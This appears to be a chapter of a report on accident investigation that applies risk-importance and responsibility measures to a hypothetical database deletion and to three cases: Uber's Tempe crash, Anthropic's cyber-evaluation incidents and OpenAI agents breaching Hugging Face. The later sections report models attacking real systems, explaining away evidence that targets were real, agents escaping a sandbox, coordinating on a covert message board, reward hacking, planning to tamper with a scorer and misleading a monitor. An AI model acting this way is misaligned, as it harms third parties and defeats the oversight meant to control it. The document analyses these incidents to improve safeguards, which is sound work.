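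The roles also change when a company goes from one agent to a thousand. Dangerous commands now arrive all the time, so they are closer to a standing condition, and the gate breaking is what triggers a loss. An investigator who still treats the command as the trigger could confuse the two roles.

Frequent *legitimate* commands, though, make a broken gate easier to notice. If administrators send their own deletions through the gate every week, they test it without extra work, and somebody will soon notice if the approval requests stop.

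### Risk achievement worth and Fussell-Vesely

Nuclear engineers have standard ways of expressing how much a component matters. Two of the most common are:

- *Risk achievement worth*: the frequency of failure with the component assumed broken, divided by the frequency as things are.
- *Fussell-Vesely importance*: the share of the present frequency that would disappear if the component worked perfectly.

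For the gate with yearly tests, the risk achievement worth is 0.2 / 0.02 = 10. Without the gate, the company would lose its database ten times as often. The Fussell-Vesely importance is (0.02 − 0) / 0.02 = 1, because in this model every deletion has to get past the gate.

Adding a route that avoids the approval gate is more instructive. Suppose administrators don't need approval, and their typing errors delete the database an average of 0.005 times a year.

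| State of the gate | Expected deletions a year | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.205 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Tested yearly | 0.025 | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Tested monthly | 0.0067 | 31 | 0.25 |

As the gate gets better, it becomes more important by the first measure and less important by the second. Both are correct, because a gate that rarely fails contributes little to the remaining risk, which leaves little to gain from improving it, but the company has come to depend on it heavily. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, therefore recommend risk achievement worth for deciding what to maintain and *risk reduction worth* for deciding what to improve. Risk reduction worth, like Fussell-Vesely, is based on a comparison with a perfect component.

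In the first row of the table, a missing gate has a risk achievement worth of 1, the lowest possible value for a safeguard, because assuming that it is broken does not increase the risk. An accident investigator who ranked the factors by this measure would mistakenly put the missing gate at the bottom of the list.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US nuclear regulator, described further limits of these measures in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). The measures depend on what the model includes, just as the gate's importance changed when the administrator's error was added. The thresholds analysts use are also somewhat arbitrary. In some applications, a component counts as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.1 or its risk achievement worth is above 100. Others use different numbers, and the committee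 says nobody knows how these choices relate to the risk of reactor core damage.

The committee also points out that analysts usually calculate importance for one component at a time, while a group can matter when none of its members does. The alert and the responder are such a group. A perfect alert with nobody on call saves no databases, so its importance is 0, and the same goes for a responder without an alert. (Some analysts define Fussell-Vesely by the combinations of faults in which a factor appears, which would give the missing alert an importance of 1. Investigators should say which definition they used.)

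### Degree of responsibility

Computer scientists have a measure that does give the alert and the responder something each. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extended the Halpern-Pearl definition of cause from a yes-or-no answer to a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that have to change before the outcome depends on the factor. Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five others have to switch before any one vote matters, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

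The missing gate has a degree of 1, because adding it would have saved the database with nothing else changed. The command and the credential also have a degree of 1, because changing either one alone would have saved the database. The missing alert has a degree of 1/2, because an alert would have helped only with one other change, which is having somebody on call. The missing responder also has a degree of 1/2.

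These numbers add up to 4 here, so they aren't shares of the blame or of anything else. They also don't reflect likelihood or effort. A command that the agent issues once in a thousand years gets the same degree as one it issues every week. Turning on the alert takes a click and filling the rota takes several people's evenings, but each counts as one change. If the investigators split the responder into "somebody on call" and "that person has access to the platform", and both were missing, the degree for every part of the response would drop to 1/3, although nothing about the company had changed.

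Degree of responsibility measures how far a factor was from being decisive on the day of the failure. Risk achievement worth and Fussell-Vesely apply to future years and depend on how often things happen. An investigator can use the degree of responsibility of 1/2 to explain why the alert belongs in the findings at all. A manager with money for only one repair should look at the frequencies.

The name "degree of responsibility" is unfortunate, because a team that sees a score of 1 beside its gate will think it has been judged at fault. Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately and calculate it from what someone believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The man who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each man thought the live bullet was equally likely to be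 in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This measure leaves out intentions and the person's alternatives, so it isn't moral blame in the usual sense.

### Agents that look for gaps

The multiplications so far assume independence, meaning that dangerous commands are no more likely when the gate is out of order than when it works. That is reasonable for a sticking valve, because whether the alarm is on doesn't affect whether the valve sticks. According to the defence manual, dependent failures can change a system's unavailability by several orders of magnitude. AI agents add a further source of dependence, because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way round it.

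Suppose the yearly-tested gate covers the ordinary delete command, but an old script can also delete the database without approval. An agent that gave up after a refusal would not use the script. If the agent keeps trying, and finds and runs the script in 30% of the cases in which the gate stops it, the chance that a dangerous command ends in a deletion is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The expected losses rise from 0.02 to about 0.07 a year. Monthly tests would reduce them only to about 0.06, because most of the losses no longer involve a broken gate.

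The credential has the same weakness. The PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file, so an agent may still have access to production in weeks when the company believes it has withdrawn that access. Pan and colleagues cite cyber evaluations in which agents defeated their containment or used an open network path to reach real systems. They recommend routing agents' actions through an independent checkpoint that the agents can't disable or alter. That would deal with the script, provided the checkpoint covers all access to the database rather than one particular command.

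The investigators can replace the guessed 30% with a count from replays that continue after the gate's refusal, at least for the routes that exist in the copy.

### Copies of the same model

A company might prefer to have a second AI agent review the commands, since people are slow and expensive. If the coding agent makes a dangerous mistake on some fraction of tasks and the reviewer errs on another fraction, multiplying the two gives the fraction on which both fail only if their errors are independent.

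*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports failure rates for two agents running on the same model. One failed 39.4% of its tasks and the other 37.2%. If the failures were independent, both agents would fail on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. This is close to the maximum possible overlap of 37.2%, the second agent's overall failure rate. When the first agent failed, the second also failed in about 92% of cases.

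The pattern also appeared when the agents never saw each other's output, so it can't be simply a matter of the first agent passing on its errors. Using a different model, even one from a different vendor, reduced the dependence but didn't remove it. These agents were doing tasks, not approving delete commands, so the 92% isn't an estimate for a reviewer. It is still a good reason not to give a second copy of the coding agent much credit as a safeguard until someone has tested it on the first one's mistakes.

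Adding more copies of a reviewer doesn't solve the problem. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models three copies that decide by majority vote, where some fraction of failures have a shared cause that defeats all three at once. Suppose each copy misses 10% of dangerous commands. If the misses are independent, at least two of the three miss the same command about 2.8% of the time. If half of each copy's misses come from a shared flaw, the figure is about 5.8%, and adding copies can't bring it below 5%. Extra copies also can't prevent failures in the software that counts the votes.

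*More Agents, More Reliable?* mentions, but doesn't evaluate, the option of calling in a person when the agents disagree. That would catch many of the independent errors but miss the shared ones, because all three reviewers agree when they have the same flaw.

Dependence also matters across companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, which worries insurers because one defect can cause losses at many customers at once. If a thousand companies each expect 0.02 deletions a year, an insurer covering them all can expect 20 claims a year. But it might see almost none for years and then several hundred in the week after a bad model update.

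### Filling in the weight

The investigators express the weight as the expected number of deletions per year after a stated repair, compared with 0.2 now. For the alert and the responder, they use the earlier estimate that together these would save about half of the databases. They leave out the typing error because the record has no row about it.

| Factor | Weight: expected deletions a year after the repair |
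|---|---|
| T | 0.02 if a change of model or instruction cuts the commands tenfold |
| K | 0.02 if the agent holds the credential 4% of the time and can't find another |
| G absent | 0.02 with a gate tested yearly; about 0.07 if the agent gets round it in 30% of refusals |
| M absent | 0.2 for the alert alone; 0.1 with a responder |
| R absent | 0.2 for the responder alone; 0.1 with an alert |

The present figure of 0.2 could easily be 0.1 or 0.4, because four deletions in 50 reruns are too few to estimate the trigger's frequency precisely. That error would change every row in the same proportion, so the company can still compare the repairs. An error in the 30% estimate of how often the agent gets round the gate after a refusal would change only the gate's row. If the true share is more than about 44%, a gate tested yearly leaves more than 0.1 deletions a year, which makes it a worse repair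 than the alert and the responder together. The investigators should therefore use their next replays to estimate that share more precisely.

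## Worked cases from AI investigations

The database case is easy to fill in because all its facts are invented. Published investigations provide good evidence for some columns of the record and almost none for others. The three cases below use the ATSB's labels. The weight column gives the closest published figure, because none of the investigators published the yearly frequencies needed for a proper weight.

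### Uber's test vehicle in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo belonging to Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was in control, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

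- *6 seconds before impact*, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
- *At 5.6 seconds*, the system detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each switch it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path.
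- *At 1.2 seconds*, the system registered an emergency. By design, it then held off braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.
- *At about 1 second*, the operator looked up.
- *At 0.2 seconds*, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision.
- *At 0.02 seconds*, the operator began to steer. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

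The question is why the car hit her at 39 mph rather than missing her or hitting her much more slowly. The comparison includes a slower impact because some of the safeguards might only have made the collision less severe.

The operator's failure to watch the road, which the NTSB named as the probable cause, was the failure of a safeguard, so the record needs a different trigger. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road, her longest glance of the trip, and nothing happened. Over the whole drive she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down at the centre console. Her inattention was therefore fairly constant across the two laps, while the pedestrian crossed only on the second. The crossing varied with the crash, so it is the trigger, whoever was to blame. (Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.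 A fuller comparison would need to know how often somebody crossed in front of one and what the operator did.)

The operator's inattention still passes the but-for test. The Board found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. The Board's staff visited the site at the same time of night and found visibility considerably better than the car's video suggests. The pedestrian appears on the video only about 2 seconds before the collision, so an investigator who relied on it might have disagreed with the Board.

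#### The disabled braking

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated what they would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Under the ATSB's definition, a factor contributes if the consequences would probably have been less serious without it, and they were less serious in all 20 simulations.

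The simulation probably overstates how well the braking system would have performed. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system's braking for pedestrians worked at up to 43 mph, and the car was traveling at 43.8 mph 1.5 seconds before impact, according to Uber's data, just before the simulated braking began. The result of 17 out of 20 also doesn't mean an 85% chance of survival, since nobody showed that the variations were equally likely.

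It is also harder than usual to imagine adding Volvo's automatic braking and changing nothing else. Both companies said that the radars in Uber's and Volvo's systems used the same frequencies, and that the car's brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. The realistic alternative is a car whose two systems had been made compatible. Uber did make Volvo's braking available after the crash, so this was eventually feasible, but the investigators would need evidence that it was feasible in March 2018.

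The Board found that disabling the braking removed a layer of redundancy and increased the risk. Yet it did not include the disabled braking in the probable cause or name it among the contributing factors, though it did list Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The Board may have counted it under "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", the first contributing factor on its list, but a reader who sees only the list would not learn that the car had a working braking system that was off.

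Fortune (2019) reported that Uber made its own but-for claim, telling the NTSB that its new software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This shows that better software could have handled the situation. It is weaker evidence about what software Uber could have had in March 2018, because the company made the changes after reviewing its operation and the Board's findings.

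#### The people who were not watching

Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Fortune noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. The Board found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed another layer of redundancy. A second operator might have seen the pedestrian, or made it awkward for the first to watch television, but nobody can test that by simulation.

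Uber also had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely reviewed the footage. Reviewing footage from earlier trips could have helped prevent the crash only if the operator had been distracted on those trips, a reviewer had noticed, and Uber had then retrained or replaced her. The ATSB's definition allows for intermediate links like these, but each link needs its own evidence.

| Factor | Made a difference? | Expected to be otherwise? | Role | Label (ATSB) | Weight |
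|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk | Yes | Yes (state law) | Trigger | Contributing factor | No figure |
| System discarded her movements when it reclassified her | Probably | Yes (the NTSB found Uber had anticipated the system's limits but managed them poorly) | Enabling condition | Contributing factor; safety issue | No figure |
| Operator not watching the road | Probably | Yes (company procedure) | Safeguard that failed | Contributing factor | No figure |
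| Volvo's braking off | Probably | Yes (design of the car), if the two systems could have worked together | Safeguard switched off | Contributing factor; safety issue | Collision avoided in 17 of 20 simulations |
| No second operator | Possibly | Yes (common practice) | Missing safeguard | Other factor that increased risk; safety issue | No figure |
| Footage rarely reviewed | Possibly, through earlier trips | Yes (Uber had cameras for the purpose) | Safeguard not used | Other factor that increased risk; safety issue | No figure |

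#### Does the Board's ranking hold?

The but-for test does not rank the operator above the braking as a cause. If we look for what changed between laps, the pedestrian comes first. If we look for a voluntary act, as Hart and Honoré do, the operator's decision to watch a show is a strong candidate, although the pedestrian also chose to cross.

The ranking is weakest under Collingwood's criterion of control. The Board itself calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, so a company can't remove it just by telling people to pay attention. Uber had much more control over the number of operators and the work needed to keep Volvo's braking on. The Board seems to have recognised this, since it addressed all six of its recommendations to regulators, an association of state motor-vehicle agencies or Uber.

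### Anthropic's evaluations with Irregular

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

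Irregular, an Israeli security company, had supplied the test environments. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. A misconfiguration had left the model with internet access, and neither company knew.

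Each of the three incidents involved a different model:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web address matched the target's name. This happened in four runs. In all four, its written reasoning eventually recognised the system as real, and it did not stop on that basis. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning considered that the internet might be real, then returned to the view that everything was simulated.
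- *An internal research model*, the newest of the three, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

#### Operational failure or alignment failure?

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and environment in which the model runs, and an alignment failure is a fault in what the model is disposed to do. In Anthropic's view, the models had done what the test asked but were mistaken, arguably reasonably, about where they were.

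Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a similar account in November 2026, when Bloomberg reported that he blamed human error and time pressure. He said Irregular had not set up its isolation controls as intended for these tests, and he blamed that configuration rather than the models subverting safeguards. He said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day, but he has disclosed few technical details. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, so the same errors may have contributed to several of them.

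Part of the disagreement comes from asking two different questions. Lahav's account addresses only why the models reached real companies *rather than fictional ones*, and the open internet connection is a good answer to that. But the connection can't explain why a model kept attacking a real company *rather than stopping*, because the model that stopped had one too.

"Closer to" is therefore another ranking of factors that were all necessary. No model in these runs found a way through a closed connection, so closing it would have kept them all from reaching a real company. A model that stopped at the first sign of a real system would have done little or no damage even with the connection open.

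Opus 4.7's behaviour is the best evidence in Anthropic's July account against Anthropic's own judgement. A false belief can't fully excuse a model that has recognised the truth and carries on. In two of the four runs, however, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The newest model's behaviour suggests that a model in the same position can do better.

But Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different scenario, so the scenario could explain the difference as easily as the model. The newest model also found that its target's cloud account was unrelated to the exercise, a clue the others may not have had. A controlled test would run each of the three models several times on every scenario, in a sealed environment that looks like the open internet.

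#### The September reassessment

Anthropic changed its diagnosis in a new assessment on 9 September and disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. The July search, which an AI agent carried out, had missed a set of transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

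noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, an IT company's summary of the assessment, describes how the explanation changed. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence selectively in favour of carrying on. The other is recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the recklessness of Mythos 5 concerns the company most.

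In the most informative test, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had recognised them as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

This shows that the session made a difference, but the session included the prompt's false statement that there was no internet. A model misled by the prompt might produce the same result as a biased one. Anthropic's reruns help distinguish these explanations. According to noze, making it clearer that the environment was real left the behaviour largely unchanged, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The false prompt therefore probably mattered less than Anthropic had suggested in July. But the reruns did not fully reproduce the original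 environment, so this is not settled.

A different incident supports the new diagnosis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access. An accidental connection therefore can't explain those actions. According to noze, they occurred in 10 of the test's 122 runs, but the tasks were different, so this figure can't be used as a rate for Irregular's tests.

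Some other sources are out of date. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), from 1 September, describes a malfunction of Anthropic's models "due to misconfiguration of test environments". Someone who counts incidents from that entry would record a fault in the test environment as a fault in the model, and would miss what the model itself contributed.

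METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is conducting an independent investigation. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that METR agreed to investigate for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It has access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Its findings don't appear to have been public by early November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that a report METR published on 5 November concerns Anthropic's use of AI in research and is separate from the investigation of the hacking.

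#### Filling in the record

The trigger is the model's attack on a real system. The open connection existed before the attack and is better treated as a missing isolation safeguard. Anthropic did not say in July how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, so a rate of six in 141,006 may greatly understate how often a model attacks when it has one.

Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests to its released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. According to noze, those classifiers would have stopped all three of the main incidents early. But leaving them on would have spoiled the measurement, so the practical fix is to repair the isolation.

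| Factor | Made a difference? | Expected to be otherwise? | Role | Label (ATSB) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked a real system | Yes | Yes (the exercise had a fictional target) | Trigger | Contributing factor | 6 of 141,006 runs in the July review |
| Internet connection open | Yes | Yes (design of the test) | Missing safeguard | Contributing factor; safety issue | No figure |
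| Prompt denied internet access and set no limits | Possibly | Yes for the denial, which was false; unclear for the limits | Enabling condition | Other factor that increased risk; safety issue | Little change in reruns with clearer evidence |
| Model disposed to explain away signs of a real target | Probably | Yes (Anthropic's own standard of behaviour) | Enabling condition | Contributing factor; safety issue | Outputs judged real: 79% out of context, 1% in the session |
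| Classifiers off | Yes, by Anthropic's later tests | No (off by design) | Safeguard switched off | Contributing factor | Would have stopped all three main incidents |
| No live monitoring of the tests | Depends on the monitor | Unclear | Missing safeguard | Other factor that increased risk; safety issue | 1% or about 50% of actions flagged |

The last row has two figures because Anthropic tried one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, with and without access to Mythos 5's chain of thought. With access, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the model's claim to be in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. Without it, the monitor flagged about 50%.

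Even 1% may be useful. If three cases made up 1% of the actions, the session had roughly 300 actions, and the monitor would have raised about three alerts. One alert is enough if somebody reads it while the model is still running. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a live monitor could have left time to act.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. In its technical report, OpenAI says that an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity and that GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, was also involved.

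OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages, which they used as a message board. From 8 July, they used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet.

Many agents had been probing the package service since May, so attempts to get out were almost a standing condition. After OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day, and one succeeded on 8 July. The attempts after the rebuild differed in whether they succeeded, so the successful escape makes a better trigger than any agent's decision to try.

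#### The factors OpenAI names

OpenAI describes "a rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It says these were underlain by *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. The company searched old transcripts and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had both increased during training runs that contributed to the incident.

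There is good evidence that the impossible tasks mattered. In OpenAI's tests, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These make up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

This is still only a correlation. The unsolved tasks are also the hardest, and agents work longer on hard tasks. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them work longer. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by giving agents the same amount of work on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

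OpenAI's description of the confluence as rare is less convincing. By its own account, agents had used the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet in May, and had taken control of the service in June. The combination that led to the break-in may have been unusual, but most of its parts had been present for weeks.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards to measure the models' full ability. When it later tested some of those safeguards in preliminary experiments, the software and instructions from its released coding product cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. The company's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

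A hundredfold reduction, though impressive for a single agent, is less effective when more than a thousand agents share what they find, because one agent that gets through can tell the rest. Multiplying the old number of break-ins by 1% would assume that the agents acted independently, but they shared their findings on the message board.

#### Would the new monitoring have prevented it?

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of its models' chains of thought. The company says the current system would have paged its security staff about the early signs more than a day before the break-in.

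Three alerts did reach OpenAI's staff around that time.

| Date | What the alert showed | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network | Traced it to ExploitGym agents misusing the package service; the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | The package service had gone down | Found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they knew of; tests resumed on 7 July |
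| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | Began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |

Such a claim needs evidence of detection, response and timing, but OpenAI's statement covers mainly detection. The report does not specify which activity would have triggered the page, or how many false alarms the monitor raises on ordinary runs. OpenAI says hindsight has improved its searches of old transcripts for this kind of behaviour. If the monitor benefited from the same work, we would expect it to do well on this incident.

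The timing is the easiest part to accept. On 19 July the staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and even a response that slow would fit within a day.

The 27 June alert is the main reason to doubt that anyone would have acted. It came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders identified the test, the message board and the misuse of the package service, but the run continued. A new monitor that paged the same people under the same rules might have had the same result, although a page quoting agents' plans to attack another company would probably have alarmed them more than a report of network scanning.

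OpenAI also now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't conclusively rule the alert a false positive within 30 minutes. The misuse on 27 June was real, so this rule would have called for a pause if the alert had counted as severe. OpenAI credits only the monitor in its claim, but the monitor and the rule are each of little use without the other, like the alert and the responder in the database case.

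Even a pause in testing might not have prevented the break-in. The staff took the service offline on 5 July, but the tests were running again on 7 July, and the agents found another way out the next day. A pause would have had to last until OpenAI either closed the routes that nobody yet knew about or removed the service from the sandboxes. OpenAI removed the service after the alert on 19 July.

#### What the agents were after

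METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI explains that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out a general way to cheat at ExploitGym within a few hours, before the attack. After reading the paper about the test, the agents wrongly feared that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating. The reason they gave most often for joining the attack was instead to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some were looking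 for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and infrastructure to share.

The repair depends on why the agents attack. If they attack because they can't solve their tasks, OpenAI should remove the unsolvable ones. That would probably help here too, because the agent that started the message board on 8 July had decided that its task had no legitimate solution. But an agent that already has an answer may attack to disguise it, even when the task is solvable. To prevent that, OpenAI would also have to change what it rewards in training and keep agents away from anything that reveals how the scorer works.

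This evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, which are weaker evidence of motive than of action, as Anthropic's reversal shows. METR and Redwood estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. We would need to know each model's share of the runs before taking that as a sign that the research model was the more dangerous of the two.

METR and Redwood can't confirm or refute the monitoring claim, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. Yet METR wants investigators to ask which safeguards were active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

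| Factor | Made a difference? | Expected to be otherwise? | Role | Label (ATSB) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escaped the sandbox on 8 July | Yes | Yes (design of the sandbox) | Trigger; it bypassed the network controls | Contributing factor; safety issue | No figure |
| 198 tasks that no model had solved | Probably | Unclear (the test's creators say some tasks may be impossible) | Enabling condition | Contributing factor; safety issue | 93% of tasks discussed on the board |
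| Training had rewarded cheating and probing | Probably | Yes (OpenAI tries to stop reward hacking) | Enabling condition | Contributing factor; safety issue | No figure |
| Production safeguards off | Probably | No (off by design) | Safeguard switched off | Contributing factor | Tendency falls below 1% of the original rate |
| Research runs lacked the current monitoring | Only with a rule to pause | Unclear | Missing safeguard | Other factor that increased risk; safety issue | Page more than a day before, by OpenAI's claim |
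| No rule to pause by default | Only with an alert that counts as severe | Yes, after 27 June (earlier warning) | Missing safeguard | Other factor that increased risk; safety issue | No figure |

The last two factors could move up to "contributing factor" if OpenAI published evidence that its monitor would have caught the activity and that a pause would have lasted.

### How the three reports treat a missing monitor

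In each case, investigators found that nobody had been watching closely enough, but they made quite different claims about what a better monitor would have done.

| | NTSB on Uber | Anthropic in July | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Review of footage of the operator | Live monitoring of test logs | Monitoring of agents' chains of thought |
| State | Available but rarely used | Not in place | Focused on internal coding, not on research runs |
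| Claim | Weak oversight of operators contributed | Would have helped to reveal the problem sooner | Would have paged staff more than a day before |
| Evidence of detection | Footage of the crash trip shows the distraction | None in July; mixed results in September | OpenAI's statement |
| Evidence that somebody would have acted | None from this crash | None | The 27 June alert counts against it; the new rule counts in favour |

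The NTSB treated the lack of footage review as one sign of a poor safety culture, along with the missing second operator and the lack of proper risk assessment. It did not claim that reviewing the footage would have prevented the crash. The poor safety culture explains why several safeguards were weak at once, but it doesn't show how much any one of them would have helped. The NTSB was more definite about the operator in the driving seat, because it could compare the operator's attention with the time available to react.

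Anthropic listed live monitoring among several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking the internet connection before the tests began. It was right to be cautious, because its September tests showed that whether monitoring would have helped depends heavily on what the monitor reads. The entry "we had no monitoring" was therefore too vague to test.

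OpenAI made the firmest claim, about a system it had built itself, and no outsider has published a check of that claim. The company could supply much of the missing evidence by running the monitor on the transcripts from May and June as well as July, and on a few weeks of ordinary research runs. It could then publish when each alert to staff would have gone out and how many other alerts they would have received that week.

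## Errors in classification and the wording of findings

Anthropic revised its diagnosis within two months because it kept testing. Most companies investigate an incident once, and any mistakes in the report go uncorrected. Some of these mistakes come from ordinary habits of causal judgement, which psychologists have measured in experiments. Others have more to do with the conditions investigators work under.

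### Blaming whoever broke a rule

The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both groups take them. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

In *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, Knobe and Fraser (2008) asked some people whether the professor caused the problem and others whether the assistant did. The receptionist would have had a pen if either the professor or the assistant had not taken one, but average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

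These people may have been answering a question about blame. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) tested this by giving 3,422 people stories in which somebody or something departs from a norm but nobody is to blame for the result. In one, a patient can get a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The doctor signs against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. People agreed more that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (3.9) than that the pharmacist's did (2.5). In another, a machine short-circuits when a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. People agreed more that the red wire caused the short circuit (4.9) than that the black wire did (2.7). The 327 participants with a philosophy post or doctorate showed the same pattern.

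Nobody blames a wire, so blame can't fully explain how people identify causes. Hitchcock and Knobe propose that people look for causes by imagining how things could have gone differently, and that they more readily imagine a normal event in place of an abnormal one than the reverse.

When one person breaks a rule, people also tend to see others as less of a cause. In the 1870 case *Carter v. Towne*, a man sold gunpowder to a child, whose mother and aunt then hid it where they knew the child could find it. The court held that the seller was not the cause of the child's injuries, because the women had been negligent. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) reproduced the effect with a story about two employees, Billy and Suzy, who delete some e-mails by logging in to a central computer at the same moment. Average agreement that Suzy caused the deletion was 4.12 when the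 company allowed both to log in, but 2.13 when it had forbidden Billy to do so, though she had done the same thing. Forbidding Billy to log in also lowered the figure for Suzy when the deleted e-mails contained viruses and everyone was better off without them.

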